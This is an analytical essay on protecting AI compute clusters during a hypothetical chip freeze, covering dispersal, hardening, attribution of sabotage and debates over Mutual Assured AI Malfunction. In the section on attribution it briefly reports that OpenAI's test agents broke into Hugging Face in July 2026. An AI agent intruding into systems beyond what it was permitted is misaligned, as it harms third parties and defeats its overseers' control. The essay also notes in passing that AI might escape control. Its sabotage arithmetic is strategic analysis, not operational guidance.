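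Tests of training across distant sites have been small. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, about 1,000 kilometers apart. It reports more than 96% of the efficiency of a single site, though it sells the hardware and had reason to publish a good result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of Google's newer method on a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, connected by ordinary internet links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model matched one trained in a single data center.

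Those models are much smaller than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, and a few thousand chips are a tiny fraction of the number at the largest site. Larger runs have used several data centers, but their developers have published few details. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples and notes that the distances between the sites aren't public. Epoch AI says that clusters of several linked campuses are still uncommon and have been demonstrated only below the largest scale. Both could be true if the data centers used for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were close together, or if those runs no longer count as large.

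Clusters could in theory be dispersed much more widely. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10 GW training run across 23 sites is technically feasible. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer fiber network would connect them. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from March 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft has already signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

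Extreme dispersal, in which volunteers train a model together over home internet connections, would leave an attacker almost nothing to target. Epoch AI finds that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year but doubts that they will gather as much compute as the leading developers this decade.

Links between sites can also fail. In 2006 an earthquake off Taiwan cut undersea cables that took 49 days to repair, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. But a site that loses its link keeps its chips, and with Google's newer method it could continue training and rejoin the others later. Manufacturers could still make fiber during a chip freeze, so a cut cable would set the owner back weeks rather than years.

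### What hardening costs

Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are hard to defend because they are large, can't move and depend on many connected systems. Operators can reduce the risk with shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate network links, which add 5–10% to a site's cost, against a possible loss of 87% of its value, according to Cawley (2026) in *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*. On those figures, the protection pays for itself if it makes such a loss 6 to 12 percentage points less likely.

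Nobody has shown that hardening protects clusters. Antoniuk cites a leaked document in which the Russian oil company Rosneft admits that many such defenses can't guarantee safety from explosions or debris. Nets can stop a small drone, but they would presumably do little against cruise missiles like those Iran said it fired at Amazon's site in Bahrain.

Burying the halls protects the chips better. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* puts the average cost of a Russian data center at 1.2 to 1.3 billion rubles per megawatt, and the cost of an underground one at 30–40% more. The extra money pays for waterproofing, ventilation, fire suppression and evacuation systems. At 80 rubles to the dollar, burial adds about $5 million to $6 million per megawatt. At the chip prices used in the previous section, the chips for each megawatt cost about $45 million. They would be worth more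 in a freeze, which would make burial look like a better bargain.

Large clusters are hard to put underground. UA.News reports that experts expect Russia to build five to ten underground data centers by 2031, with 5 to 10 MW each. Even ten 10 MW sites would have only 100 MW in total, enough for about 830 racks of GB200 chips, compared with 3,000 racks at the 30-unit site from the previous section. An underground cluster also needs outside power and somewhere to release its heat, so burial does more to keep the chips intact than to keep them running.

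Smaller installations can be proportionally much more expensive to protect. *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) gives the example of a battalion's field computing unit, which might cost $2 million by itself and $5 million with hardening, backup power and cooling. Air defense is also more efficient when units are concentrated. One battery can guard 30 units at a single site, but only one if they are spread over 30 distant sites.

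Spare parts and duplicate cooling are cheap ways to shorten an outage. Factories could still make pumps, cooling units and network equipment during a freeze, so an owner could stock them without giving up any compute, but keeping spare accelerators would mean leaving working chips idle.

Much of the current advice is about keeping services running. Russia's digital ministry puts data centers in its top protection tier if losing them could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, and in the second tier if the outage could last four hours or more, the Kyiv Independent reports. That makes sense for banks and tax offices, but if chip supply were frozen, a training cluster that could safely be offline for a month might deserve more protection than a government website, because its chips could not be replaced.

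### What governments and companies did in 2026

Russia has done the most to protect its data centers, and it started before Ukraine hit Yandex. On August 24 Putin signed a decree that lets the state temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its owners fail to protect it from threats such as drones, according to Meduza's *Putin signs decree allowing state takeover of Russian infrastructure* (2026). Antoniuk reports that data centers serving government agencies, banks and large service providers are also affected, and that some operators had begun strengthening defenses around their outdoor equipment.

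After the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry recommended camouflage, drone defenses and electronic warfare for existing data centers, and underground halls for the most important ones. Its guidelines also call for operators to shield server rooms, cooling and power supplies from blast and debris, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to move its data centers underground due to Ukrainian attacks*. Russian IT firms expect the measures to raise prices by about 10%. One regional governor proposed putting data centers in old open-pit mines.

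Russia also tried to use its remaining capacity more carefully. A decree of November 2 requires data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state, which can claim it at 24 hours' notice, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*. *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the strikes had pushed Russian cloud servers to 90% of capacity. At that level, the reserve would take all the spare capacity.

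Using data centers abroad would give Russia spare capacity, and the government has begun to allow it. Companies can temporarily use foreign data centers if the government approves, according to TechRadar's *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers*, and some have been looking at Kazakhstan. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, says companies should put their data centers underground instead. The underground halls will take years to build, but a foreign host could cut off its Russian customers.

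Ukraine chose foreign hosts much earlier. Kaluderovic reports that by mid-2022 its ministries, universities, companies and citizens had moved more than 10,000 terabytes of data to foreign-run clouds. She warns that this makes the army dependent on links that Russia can jam, and recommends keeping some computing in Ukraine and near the front. The Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov told the newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* in October that Ukraine had decided to move all its data centers underground. No Ukrainian official seems to have confirmed this, and Russian commentators have an interest in portraying Ukraine as under pressure.

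The war has made data centers in the Gulf more expensive to insure, according to Martin. The planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE is reportedly under review. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Higher premiums may persuade investors to build elsewhere or to spend more on protection. If chip supply were frozen, though, insurance would be worth much less to the owner, because a payout could rebuild the hall but couldn't buy new chips.

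In the United States, these measures are mostly proposals. Kaluderovic says American governments still treat data centers mainly as commercial real estate. She wants them to require companies to spread computing capacity across the country and harden its power supply. The 2025 *War on the Rocks* essay calls for rules on who defends privately owned data centers, the use of several cloud companies for important work, and procedures for the state to take over critical resources in an emergency. Using several companies also addresses the danger of malware spreading through one company's systems, which could affect even sites thousands of kilometers apart. The five largest owners held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and their share has risen since.

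### How many sites would an attacker have to destroy?

The next table compares four ways for A to arrange its 100 units. All the numbers are invented. In this example, an attack either destroys a whole site or fails, and air defense is stronger when there are fewer sites to guard.

| A's layout | Sites B must destroy to remove half of A's compute | Chance that one attack succeeds | Attacks needed on average |
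|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: 5 sites of 14 units and 15 of 2 units | 4 | 40% | 10 |
| Mixed: 4 buried sites of 12.5 units and 50 of 1 unit | 4 | 20% | 20 |
| Spread: 25 sites of 4 units | 13 | 60% | 22 |
| Widely spread: 100 sites of 1 unit | 50 | 80% | 63 |

The widely spread layout is the hardest to destroy, even though its sites have the weakest defenses. For the concentrated layout to survive as many attacks, A would have to stop about 94% of them. The small sites needn't be unusual, since a unit of 100 racks needs about 12 MW, not much more than the underground halls that experts expect Russia to build.

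Wide dispersal also reduces what B gains from each attack. Suppose B has 50 units and destroys four of A's sites. In the concentrated layout, A loses 56 units and B's compute share rises from 33% to 53%. In the widely dispersed layout, A loses 4 units and B's share rises to 34%. If, for illustration, a 100% share is worth $1 trillion a year, destroying the four sites is worth about $200 billion a year to B in the first case and $9 billion in the second. Dozens of attacks would also be much harder to carry out in secret than four.

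Dispersal may reduce how much training A's chips do, though not how many chips A has, since the freeze fixes that number. Suppose A loses 10% of its training output and uses half its compute for training. It then loses the work of 5 units every year, whether or not B attacks. Compared with a concentrated layout in which B would destroy four sites at the start of the freeze, dispersal is better for A once it thinks that attack is more than about 10% likely. If the loss were only 4%, as in Nvidia's test, the threshold would be about 4%.

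Moving the chips is a smaller problem, provided A has somewhere to put them. If the 70 units in A's five large sites each spent two months out of service, A would lose about 12 unit-years, or 2% of the work its 100 units could do in a five-year freeze. But building 100 sites from scratch could take longer than the freeze, because each needs a grid connection and suitable cooling.

The mixed layout avoids most of the efficiency loss because it spreads only inference and keeps training in a few buried halls. But those halls would hold all of A's research, and B might care more about stopping that than about halving A's total compute. A could reduce the risk by training in four independent groups, one in each hall, so that losing a hall would slow the work but not stop it.

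### Would dispersal make a rival more suspicious?

Large data centers are easy to watch. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite images and building permits, and governments have better images. According to Transformer, some people worry that decentralized training would make it much harder for governments to know who has enough compute to train the most advanced models. This uncertainty would make attacks harder to plan, but it could also make them more tempting. Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden investments implies that B might attack on suspicion if it couldn't see what A was building.

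A global freeze would remove some of this danger. If A can't buy new chips, B can use records of earlier sales to estimate a rough upper limit on A's stock, even without knowing where the chips are. But dispersal would still make it harder for B to tell what the chips were doing. A training run spread across 25 sites could look like 25 ordinary data centers, so B might fear that A was close to a decisive model when A was only serving customers. An agreement to limit large training runs would also be harder to verify.

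A can benefit from spreading out its sites without hiding them. If A had 100 sites of equal size, it could tell B where they all are, and perhaps let inspectors count the chips, and B would still have to destroy 50 sites to remove half of A's compute. This openness would make an attack easier to plan, but it would also give B less reason to suspect a secret buildup.

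## Could an attacker avoid being identified?

An attacker that nobody can identify has little to fear from retaliation. In the earlier example, secretly destroying 11.5 of A's 100 units was worth about $140 billion to B over a five-year freeze. If retaliation would cost B $300 billion, B would lose by attacking if A were certain to identify it. B would expect to gain if it thought the chance of being identified was below about 47%.

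Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, to a standard that justifies a response. After a fire wrecks a cluster, the owner has three questions to answer:

- What failed, and did somebody make it fail?
- Who was responsible?
- Is the proof good enough to act on in public?

An attacker can escape punishment if the victim gets stuck on any of them.

### A matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that investigators gradually reduce their uncertainty about who was responsible, and that governments decide how much effort to spend on doing so. Earlier writers often treated attribution as a technical problem that investigators could either solve or not. Technical analysts study how the attack worked. Others work out what skills, money and intelligence it needed, which rules out most suspects. Senior officials then ask who had a reason to do it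 and how to respond. More time and money produce better answers, so a government that has lost a lot will usually find out more than one that has lost a little.

*Tipping the Scales* (Lindsay, 2015) formally models a similar idea. In the model, more ambitious attacks are harder to keep secret, and victims are more willing to pay to investigate and respond to them. This would explain why small anonymous attacks are common and large ones are rare. On this view, B might get away with ruining a few racks, but the loss of 40 units would set off the biggest investigation A could mount.

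Later work is less reassuring. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, argues that knowing who attacked isn't enough to deter attacks. States must also do further analysis, and the time and knowledge this takes discourage them from relying on punishment. *Honing Cyber Attribution* presents a method for identifying states that delegate attacks to outsiders. The method also aims to correct false positives, in which investigators blame a state that wasn't involved.

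### Knowing who did it and proving it

Stuxnet went unnoticed for months. Once researchers found it, its complexity suggested that a state had built it, and few states had both the skill and the motive. Most experts blame the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted responsibility in the more than fifteen years since.

The Nord Stream case shows how long public proof can take. On September 26, 2022, explosions destroyed three of the four pipelines built to carry Russian gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. It was soon clear that this was sabotage, but Western suspicion first fell on Moscow, while President Putin blamed the United States and Britain, according to DCNews' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations. German prosecutors later focused on a group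 that had rented a yacht, the *Andromeda*, and reported traces of underwater explosives on board.

Italian police arrested the main suspect, the former Ukrainian officer Serhii Kuznetsov, in August 2025. Ford (2026) reports in *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* that prosecutors charged him on July 1, 2026, more than 45 months after the explosions, and said he had acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities. Kuznetsov denies the charges. Taha (2026) reports in *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts* that Ukraine's prosecutor general denied the country was involved and proposed a joint investigation with Germany. The offer is hard to interpret because a guilty government would also have reason to make it.

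In December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice found it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the Nord Stream explosions, and its wording pointed to Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *German Court Says Ukraine Linked to Nord Stream Explosions*. But the decision, *StB 60/25*, was about whether to keep a suspect in custody, which requires strong suspicion rather than the proof needed for a conviction.

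The trial opened in Hamburg on October 14, 2026, and should last until February 2027, according to Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026). In November a harbormaster told the court that the crew had paid in cash and bought an unusual amount of fuel, dpa-AFX's *Nord-Stream-Prozess* reports. His testimony fits the charge but doesn't prove it, and the defense says four years of investigation have produced only circumstantial evidence.

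Germany's allies also disagreed about what to do. The Kyiv Independent reports that a Polish court refused to extradite a second suspect and released him, and that Croatia detained him almost a year later. So whether proof is good enough to act on depends partly on who is judging it.

If B attacked a cluster at the start of a five-year freeze and A took as long as Germany did to bring charges, B would have its advantage for three quarters of the freeze before A made its case in court. But intelligence agencies can reach a conclusion much sooner from sources they can't reveal, and A's government might respond in secret without waiting for a court. B would be unwise to treat the lack of a public accusation as evidence that A doesn't know who did it.

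### Accident or sabotage?

In the Baltic cable cases, investigators often know which ship did the damage but can't easily prove that it was deliberate. Most of the recent incidents involved ships dragging their anchors, according to Reuters' *Finland practices ship boardings at sea to stop undersea sabotage*.

In December 2024 Finland detained the tanker *Eagle S*, which investigators said had damaged power and telecommunications cables with its anchor. A Finnish court dismissed the case because prosecutors couldn't prove intent, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

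A year later, the same kind of damage did lead to convictions. The cargo ship *Fitburg* damaged two telecommunications cables while dragging its anchor for about 130 kilometers, across nine cables and a gas pipeline. The crew had raised the anchor when they left St. Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* (2026) reports that the boatswain also helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after Finnish authorities first made contact. In November 2026, a Finnish court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months.

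Prosecutors didn't claim that the captain had explicitly ordered anyone to lower the anchor. The court convicted him and another crew member, reasoning that they must have known it was dragging, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal. The convictions don't establish whether Russia asked them to drag the anchor.

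Finland had the advantage of a ship and crew to examine. Reuters notes that the first suspect ship sailed away before the authorities could act, but they had control of the latest one within hours. During a freeze, the owner of a burned cluster would want to clean and restart its surviving chips as soon as possible, but cleaning could destroy the evidence of what started the fire.

Chips often fail without an attack. At the annual failure rates of 2% to 9% that seemed plausible earlier, a site with 216,000 chips would lose between 360 and 1,620 in an average month. If the failures were independent, the monthly count would rarely vary by more than about a hundred, so 500 extra failures in a month would stand out. The owner still might not know whether an attack caused them, because a bad batch or a cooling fault can also ruin many chips at once.

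An attacker could stay within the normal variation in failure rates, but then it couldn't do much damage. Suppose B secretly raised A's failure rate by one percentage point, so that A lost about one more unit a year. Over a five-year freeze, B's gain in compute share would be worth about $28 billion at the illustrative value used earlier, compared with $600 billion for destroying 40 units at the start.

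**Fires.** A fire can destroy far more and still look like an accident. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center took more than 600 public systems offline, and people could explain it without suspecting an attack. Suppose A keeps 70 of its units in five sites of 14 units each. One fire that destroyed a site would raise B's share from 33% to 37%, a gain worth about $34 billion a year. But B would need three such fires to destroy about 40 units. If accidents caused a fire of that size once every five years on average, the chance of three or more in one year would be about 0.1%. A would have good reason to conclude that somebody was setting the fires, even with no physical evidence.

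A cruise missile strike wouldn't be mistaken for a fault, and radar and wreckage usually reveal who fired the missile. Iran's Revolutionary Guard didn't try to hide its attacks on Amazon. Attacks with small drones, like the one that hit Iran's workshop at Karaj, are easier to deny because a team can launch the drones from close by. Even the intended target can be unclear, as it was at Yandex's site in Sasovo.

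### How motive can mislead

In a freeze with two main rivals, B would be the obvious suspect whenever A lost a cluster. That helps A if B is guilty, but it could also make A blame B for an accident.

Suppose again that accidents cause one very large fire at A's sites every five years. The next table shows how likely A should think it is that B set a particular fire, depending on how often A expects B to set such fires. The last column is for cases where investigators have also found evidence, such as an unexplained visitor, that is four times as likely after an attack as after an accident.

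| How often A expects B to set a fire | Chance that B set this one | Chance after the investigators' find |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 9% | 29% |
| Once in 5 years | 50% | 80% |
| Once in 2 years | 71% | 91% |

The physical evidence is the same in every row. If punishing an innocent B would do A four times as much harm as letting a guilty B go, A should act only when it is more than 80% sure. A freeze that moved A from the first row to the last would push A past that threshold, although B might have done nothing. A would also be counting the motive twice if its investigators had already considered the motive when they judged the visitor suspicious.

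The table covers only B and accidents. Other suspects include a third state that wants to weaken A or start a fight between A and B, a disgruntled employee, and activists who want to slow AI everywhere. Early suspicion can mislead, as the Nord Stream sabotage showed. Russia was suspected at first, but German prosecutors eventually named Ukraine, which Germany was supporting in a war.

Suspicion of one state can also shield others from blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) models a victim that faces several possible attackers and has only unreliable evidence of who attacked. If one of them becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects the others less, so they become more willing to attack too. Some improvements in the victim's ability to identify attackers can even weaken deterrence. In a freeze, the more A expected an attack from B, the safer a third state would be in attacking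 A.

Edwards and colleagues (2017) model when a victim should blame a suspected attacker. They show that an accident or a mischievous third party can break a peace that both rivals would prefer to keep, and that under some conditions a victim does better to tolerate an attack than to accuse anyone. A would find it hard to tolerate an attack during a freeze, since the loss would be permanent and B might take A's silence as permission to try again.

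In July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI discovered they were responsible about a week after the intrusion ended. If this had happened between two rival states during a freeze, the victim could have blamed the wrong government in that week.

### What the attacker can't see

B would have a similar problem finding out how much it had destroyed, as the long dispute over Stuxnet's damage suggests. The more secret the attack, the harder this is. B can look for collapsed roofs in satellite images after an open strike, but the building may look normal after a covert one. B would then need sources inside the company, and A might be watching for anyone who asked.

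Outsiders can learn more about damage to a commercial cloud than to a training cluster. Amazon had to tell its customers in the Gulf what it could and couldn't recover, but the owner of a cluster that only trains models has no outside customers to inform. That owner could play down the damage to reassure investors, as Yandex may have done with its supercomputers, or exaggerate it to win sympathy and persuade B to stop.

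A public accusation could tell B how well its attack had worked because, to convince its allies, A might have to show what had failed and how. A could share the evidence privately, but then fewer governments would be in a position to condemn B.

Overestimating the damage would also make B easier to catch, because it would need more attacks to reach its goal. Suppose B wants to destroy 40 of A's units, expects each covert attack to destroy 10, and faces a 10% chance of exposure per attack. Four attacks would give B a 34% chance of exposure. If each attack destroyed only five units, B would need eight attacks, and the chance would rise to 57%. If B stopped after four because it believed its estimate, A would still have 80 units and B's share would be 38% instead of the 45% it planned.

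## Would the threat of retaliation prevent an attack?

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making it expect to end up worse off if it does. Even an attacker that expects its victim to identify it must still guess how the victim would respond. In the earlier example, B lost by attacking if A was certain to identify it, but that result depended on A inflicting $300 billion of damage in return, which A might be unable or unwilling to do.

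### Punishment and denial

A state can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, which strategists call deterrence by punishment, or by making the attack likely to fail or not worth the trouble, which they call deterrence by denial. In the earlier formula for when an attack is worthwhile, denial lowers B's gain in compute share (g) and punishment raises B's expected cost (C).

Dispersal and hardening work by denial, so they protect A even if it never learns who attacked or B doubts its resolve. Threatening punishment takes fewer resources, because A uses them only if it carries out the threat. But A must be able to identify B and hurt it, and B must believe that A would retaliate. B has some reason to doubt this, because retaliation won't rebuild a destroyed cluster and may provoke another attack.

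The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar doubt during the Cold War. Each kept enough nuclear weapons safe from a surprise attack to destroy the other in retaliation, so neither could gain by firing first. This is known as mutual assured destruction (MAD).

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an equivalent for AI, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless, and that losing control of the AI would endanger everyone. Rivals that understand this would watch one another's projects and sabotage any that seem close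 to success. Sabotage would be possible because the most advanced AI needs huge data centers that are hard to hide or protect. Expecting it, no state would make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. A worried state would begin by spying on the rival project, then damage it covertly, then move to cyberattacks that it makes little effort to hide. Physical attacks on data centers are a last resort. If the conflict widened beyond that, a state might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

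They believe that states will behave roughly this way whatever anyone recommends, and they propose measures to make it less dangerous. Rivals, they say, should tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go. Rivals should also build data centers far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that another state might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections, partly done by AI, could help states tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers.

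Under MAIM, B threatens to attack A's clusters to stop A from racing ahead, but A could threaten to retaliate if B attacks. If B believes A, then B's own threat is empty. This is one of Wildeford and Delaney's main objections to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war even by using the milder methods on the ladder.

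Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. They argue that a state sabotages a rival's project because the project threatens it, and that the risk of losing the project deters the rival whoever the saboteur is. This distinguishes MAIM from MAD, but fear of A's retaliation could still stop B from sabotaging anything.

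### Would a rival know when to act?

MAIM also requires each state to recognize a dangerous project in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states could:

- Chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but progress also depends on new methods that satellites can't see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that it had developed for much less than American companies spent.
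- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it and governments can respond.
- Many developers, some with several sites, would stretch any intelligence service.
- Spying causes tension itself, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

Both attacking needlessly and acting too late could be disastrous. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotaging it. Or the United States could miss a new method until China had an unbeatable lead. He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to.

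Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a clear trigger, which they call an intelligence recursion: AI systems designing their successors without human help. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals time to act. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is less confident that a usable warning exists and thinks the process might take only days or weeks.

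Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a trigger can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But nobody knows whether any state wanted to. Wildeford and Delaney describe another problem, which they call salami slicing. A developer could hand over its research to AI systems a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

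Hendrycks and Khoja also reply, more convincingly, that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a state that had already prepared attacks on its rival's data centers could act on a false alarm more quickly.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a similar arrangement and conclude that it would be stable only while states could easily see and sabotage each other's projects. Developers would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, the same as in a US race to dominate AI.

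### Would it have the will and the means?

Some critics doubt that states would carry out the threat at all. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, as he recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. This objection is stronger against an attack on a rival's share of compute than against an attempt to stop one project. B might delay a single training run by damaging a few sites, but the five largest American sites held only about 18% of the country's AI compute in late 2026.

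The RAND critique also claims that the threat of attack wouldn't be enough to deter a state from racing. The state would lose its project whether it gave it up or raced ahead and was attacked, so it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. They add that racing despite warnings would reveal the state's intentions, and rivals could then justify stronger measures.

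Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tries to put numbers on the whole argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States leads and breaks MAIM into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | about 60% |
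| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would constrain American AI. They are one analyst's judgments, but they show how a strategy can be likely to fail even if each step is fairly plausible.

The first two claims depend partly on how fast AI improves. If it improved very quickly, China might not notice a dangerous American lead until it was too late. If it improved slowly, China could hope to keep up by copying or stealing American models, and would have less reason to attack. MAIM works best between these extremes, when a dangerous lead takes months or years to develop.

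Delaney also thinks China might hold back for fear of escalation, especially if the United States had publicly promised to retaliate. American leaders might also mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about how much AI will change deterrence.

### How a freeze changes the threat

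In a freeze, B would gain compute share by destroying any large cluster, even one that only recommended videos, because A could otherwise move the machines to more important work. B wouldn't need to know how close A was to superintelligence or decide how much progress should trigger an attack. Under MAIM, A can avoid sabotage by not racing. But if B wants A's chips gone whatever they are doing, neither restraint nor inspections that prove a data center is harmless will protect A.

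The RAND objection about costs is also weaker in a freeze, because a state would have much more reason to heed a warning. If it gave up a dangerous project, it could still use its chips for something else, but if it raced ahead and lost its clusters, it would have neither the project nor the chips.

A freeze also makes ordinary retaliation more workable. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence succeed and find that MAIM fails or may fail each one. The last column of the table instead applies these conditions to A's threat to retaliate if B destroys a cluster during a freeze.

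| Condition | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney | A's threat to retaliate in a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | No, because AI progress is gradual | Yes for a strike, less so for a fire |
| Visible in time | No, because states could hide projects | Yes, because A would notice the loss |
| Clear attribution | No | Usually for a strike, often not for sabotage |
| Means of reply survive | Unclear | Yes, because missiles don't depend on clusters |
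| Reply likely to succeed | Unclear | Depends on how well B has protected its clusters |
| Weapons stay under control | Unclear, because AI might escape control | Yes for missiles, less certain for malware |
| Both sides understand the rules | Not yet | Not yet |

Retaliation during a chip freeze is therefore closer to nuclear deterrence than MAIM is, at least after an open strike. But losing AI chips usually can't threaten a country's survival the way nuclear weapons can.

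### The arithmetic of an exchange

A's best reply might be to destroy B's chips, which B couldn't replace either. Each side would then have a reason not to attack, since it could lose its own installed compute. The next table shows the results of two possible replies when A starts with 100 units and B with 50.

| | A's units | B's units | B's compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 50 | 33% |
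| B destroys 40% of A's units | 60 | 50 | 45% |
| A replies by destroying 40% of B's units | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| A instead replies by destroying 40 of B's units | 60 | 10 | 14% |

If A retaliates by destroying the same percentage of B's chips, B's share returns to where it started and both states have fewer chips. If A instead destroys as many chips as it lost, B loses four fifths of its chips and ends up far behind.

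Proportional retaliation is therefore a weak deterrent if B cares only about its share of compute. At worst, B gains nothing, and if A hesitates, B comes out ahead. B would be more cautious if it needed a fixed amount of compute. If each state needs 45 units for vital work, for example, A still has enough with 60 units after the retaliation, but B falls short with 30.

The 40-unit reply punishes B whichever way B measures its position, but it deters an attack only if B thinks it likely enough. At the illustrative value used earlier, an unanswered attack is worth about $600 billion to B over a five-year freeze. If A promptly destroys 40 of B's units in return, B loses about $950 billion instead. Ignoring other costs, B would attack only if it put the chance of that reply below about 39%.

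If both stocks were tripling every year, B would gain only about $90 billion from an unanswered attack and lose about $115 billion if A retaliated. Retaliation would have to be at least 45% likely to deter B, compared with 39% in a freeze. A freeze increases the loss from retaliation slightly more than the gain from attacking. But it also makes costs that don't involve chips, such as sanctions or condemnation, matter less. Without a freeze, a $100 billion penalty would cancel the whole gain, but in a freeze it would cancel only a sixth.

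Delay weakens the threat of retaliation. If A needed two years to prove who had attacked it, B would have its higher share for two of the five years and the lower one for three. B would then attack unless it thought retaliation was at least 65% likely. Retaliation after the freeze would hurt B much less, because B could buy new chips.

### Would hitting back pay?

A country gains more by retaliating in a freeze than after a nuclear attack, when destroying its enemy's cities would gain it little and its threat to do so can therefore seem hollow. After B's attack on its clusters, A could raise its share from 55% to 86% by destroying 40 of B's units, for the same reason that B's share rose when it attacked. B should therefore expect retaliation even from a government that has no interest in revenge.

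The same reasoning gives B a motive to attack again. Suppose B destroys another 40 of A's units. A now has 20 units and B has 10, so B again has a third of their combined compute, but that total has fallen from 150 units to 30. On the scale of this example, the rest of the world has about 33 units, so A and B together now have less compute than everyone else, which can't be seen from their shares relative to each other.

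Arnold's fear that each side will rush to strike first applies less here. If each side can destroy 40 of the other's units even after being attacked, the result is 60 units to 10 whoever strikes first. A gains nothing by going first, because its missiles would survive B's attack. Going first would help if the victim might not retaliate, or if the destroyed clusters had been running the software that defended the rest.

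### Who has enough to lose?

Threats to destroy chips deter the smaller side more than the larger one, provided that both can find the same number of targets. Suppose A has 100 units and B has 50, so A holds 67% of the total. If A attacks first and destroys 20 of B's units, its share rises to 77%. If B then destroys 20 of A's, A still has 73%, so it has gained by attacking. B would have to destroy 40 of A's units to restore the original ratio, and more than 40 to punish A.

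But the threat of retaliation is weaker when the attacker has few chips to lose. By the earlier estimates, the American lead over China in installed compute is about 5 to 1. If B had only 20 units to A's 100, destroying 40 of A's would raise B's share from 17% to 25%. If A then destroyed all of B's chips, B would end up only 17 points below its original share. That threat would still deter B if B thought A was more than a third likely to carry it out, compared with 27% in the first example.

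A state with almost no AI chips can attack a rival's clusters without fearing retaliation against its own. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states with weak AI programs might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. To deter such a state, A would have to threaten something other than the state's clusters, which makes a wider conflict more likely.

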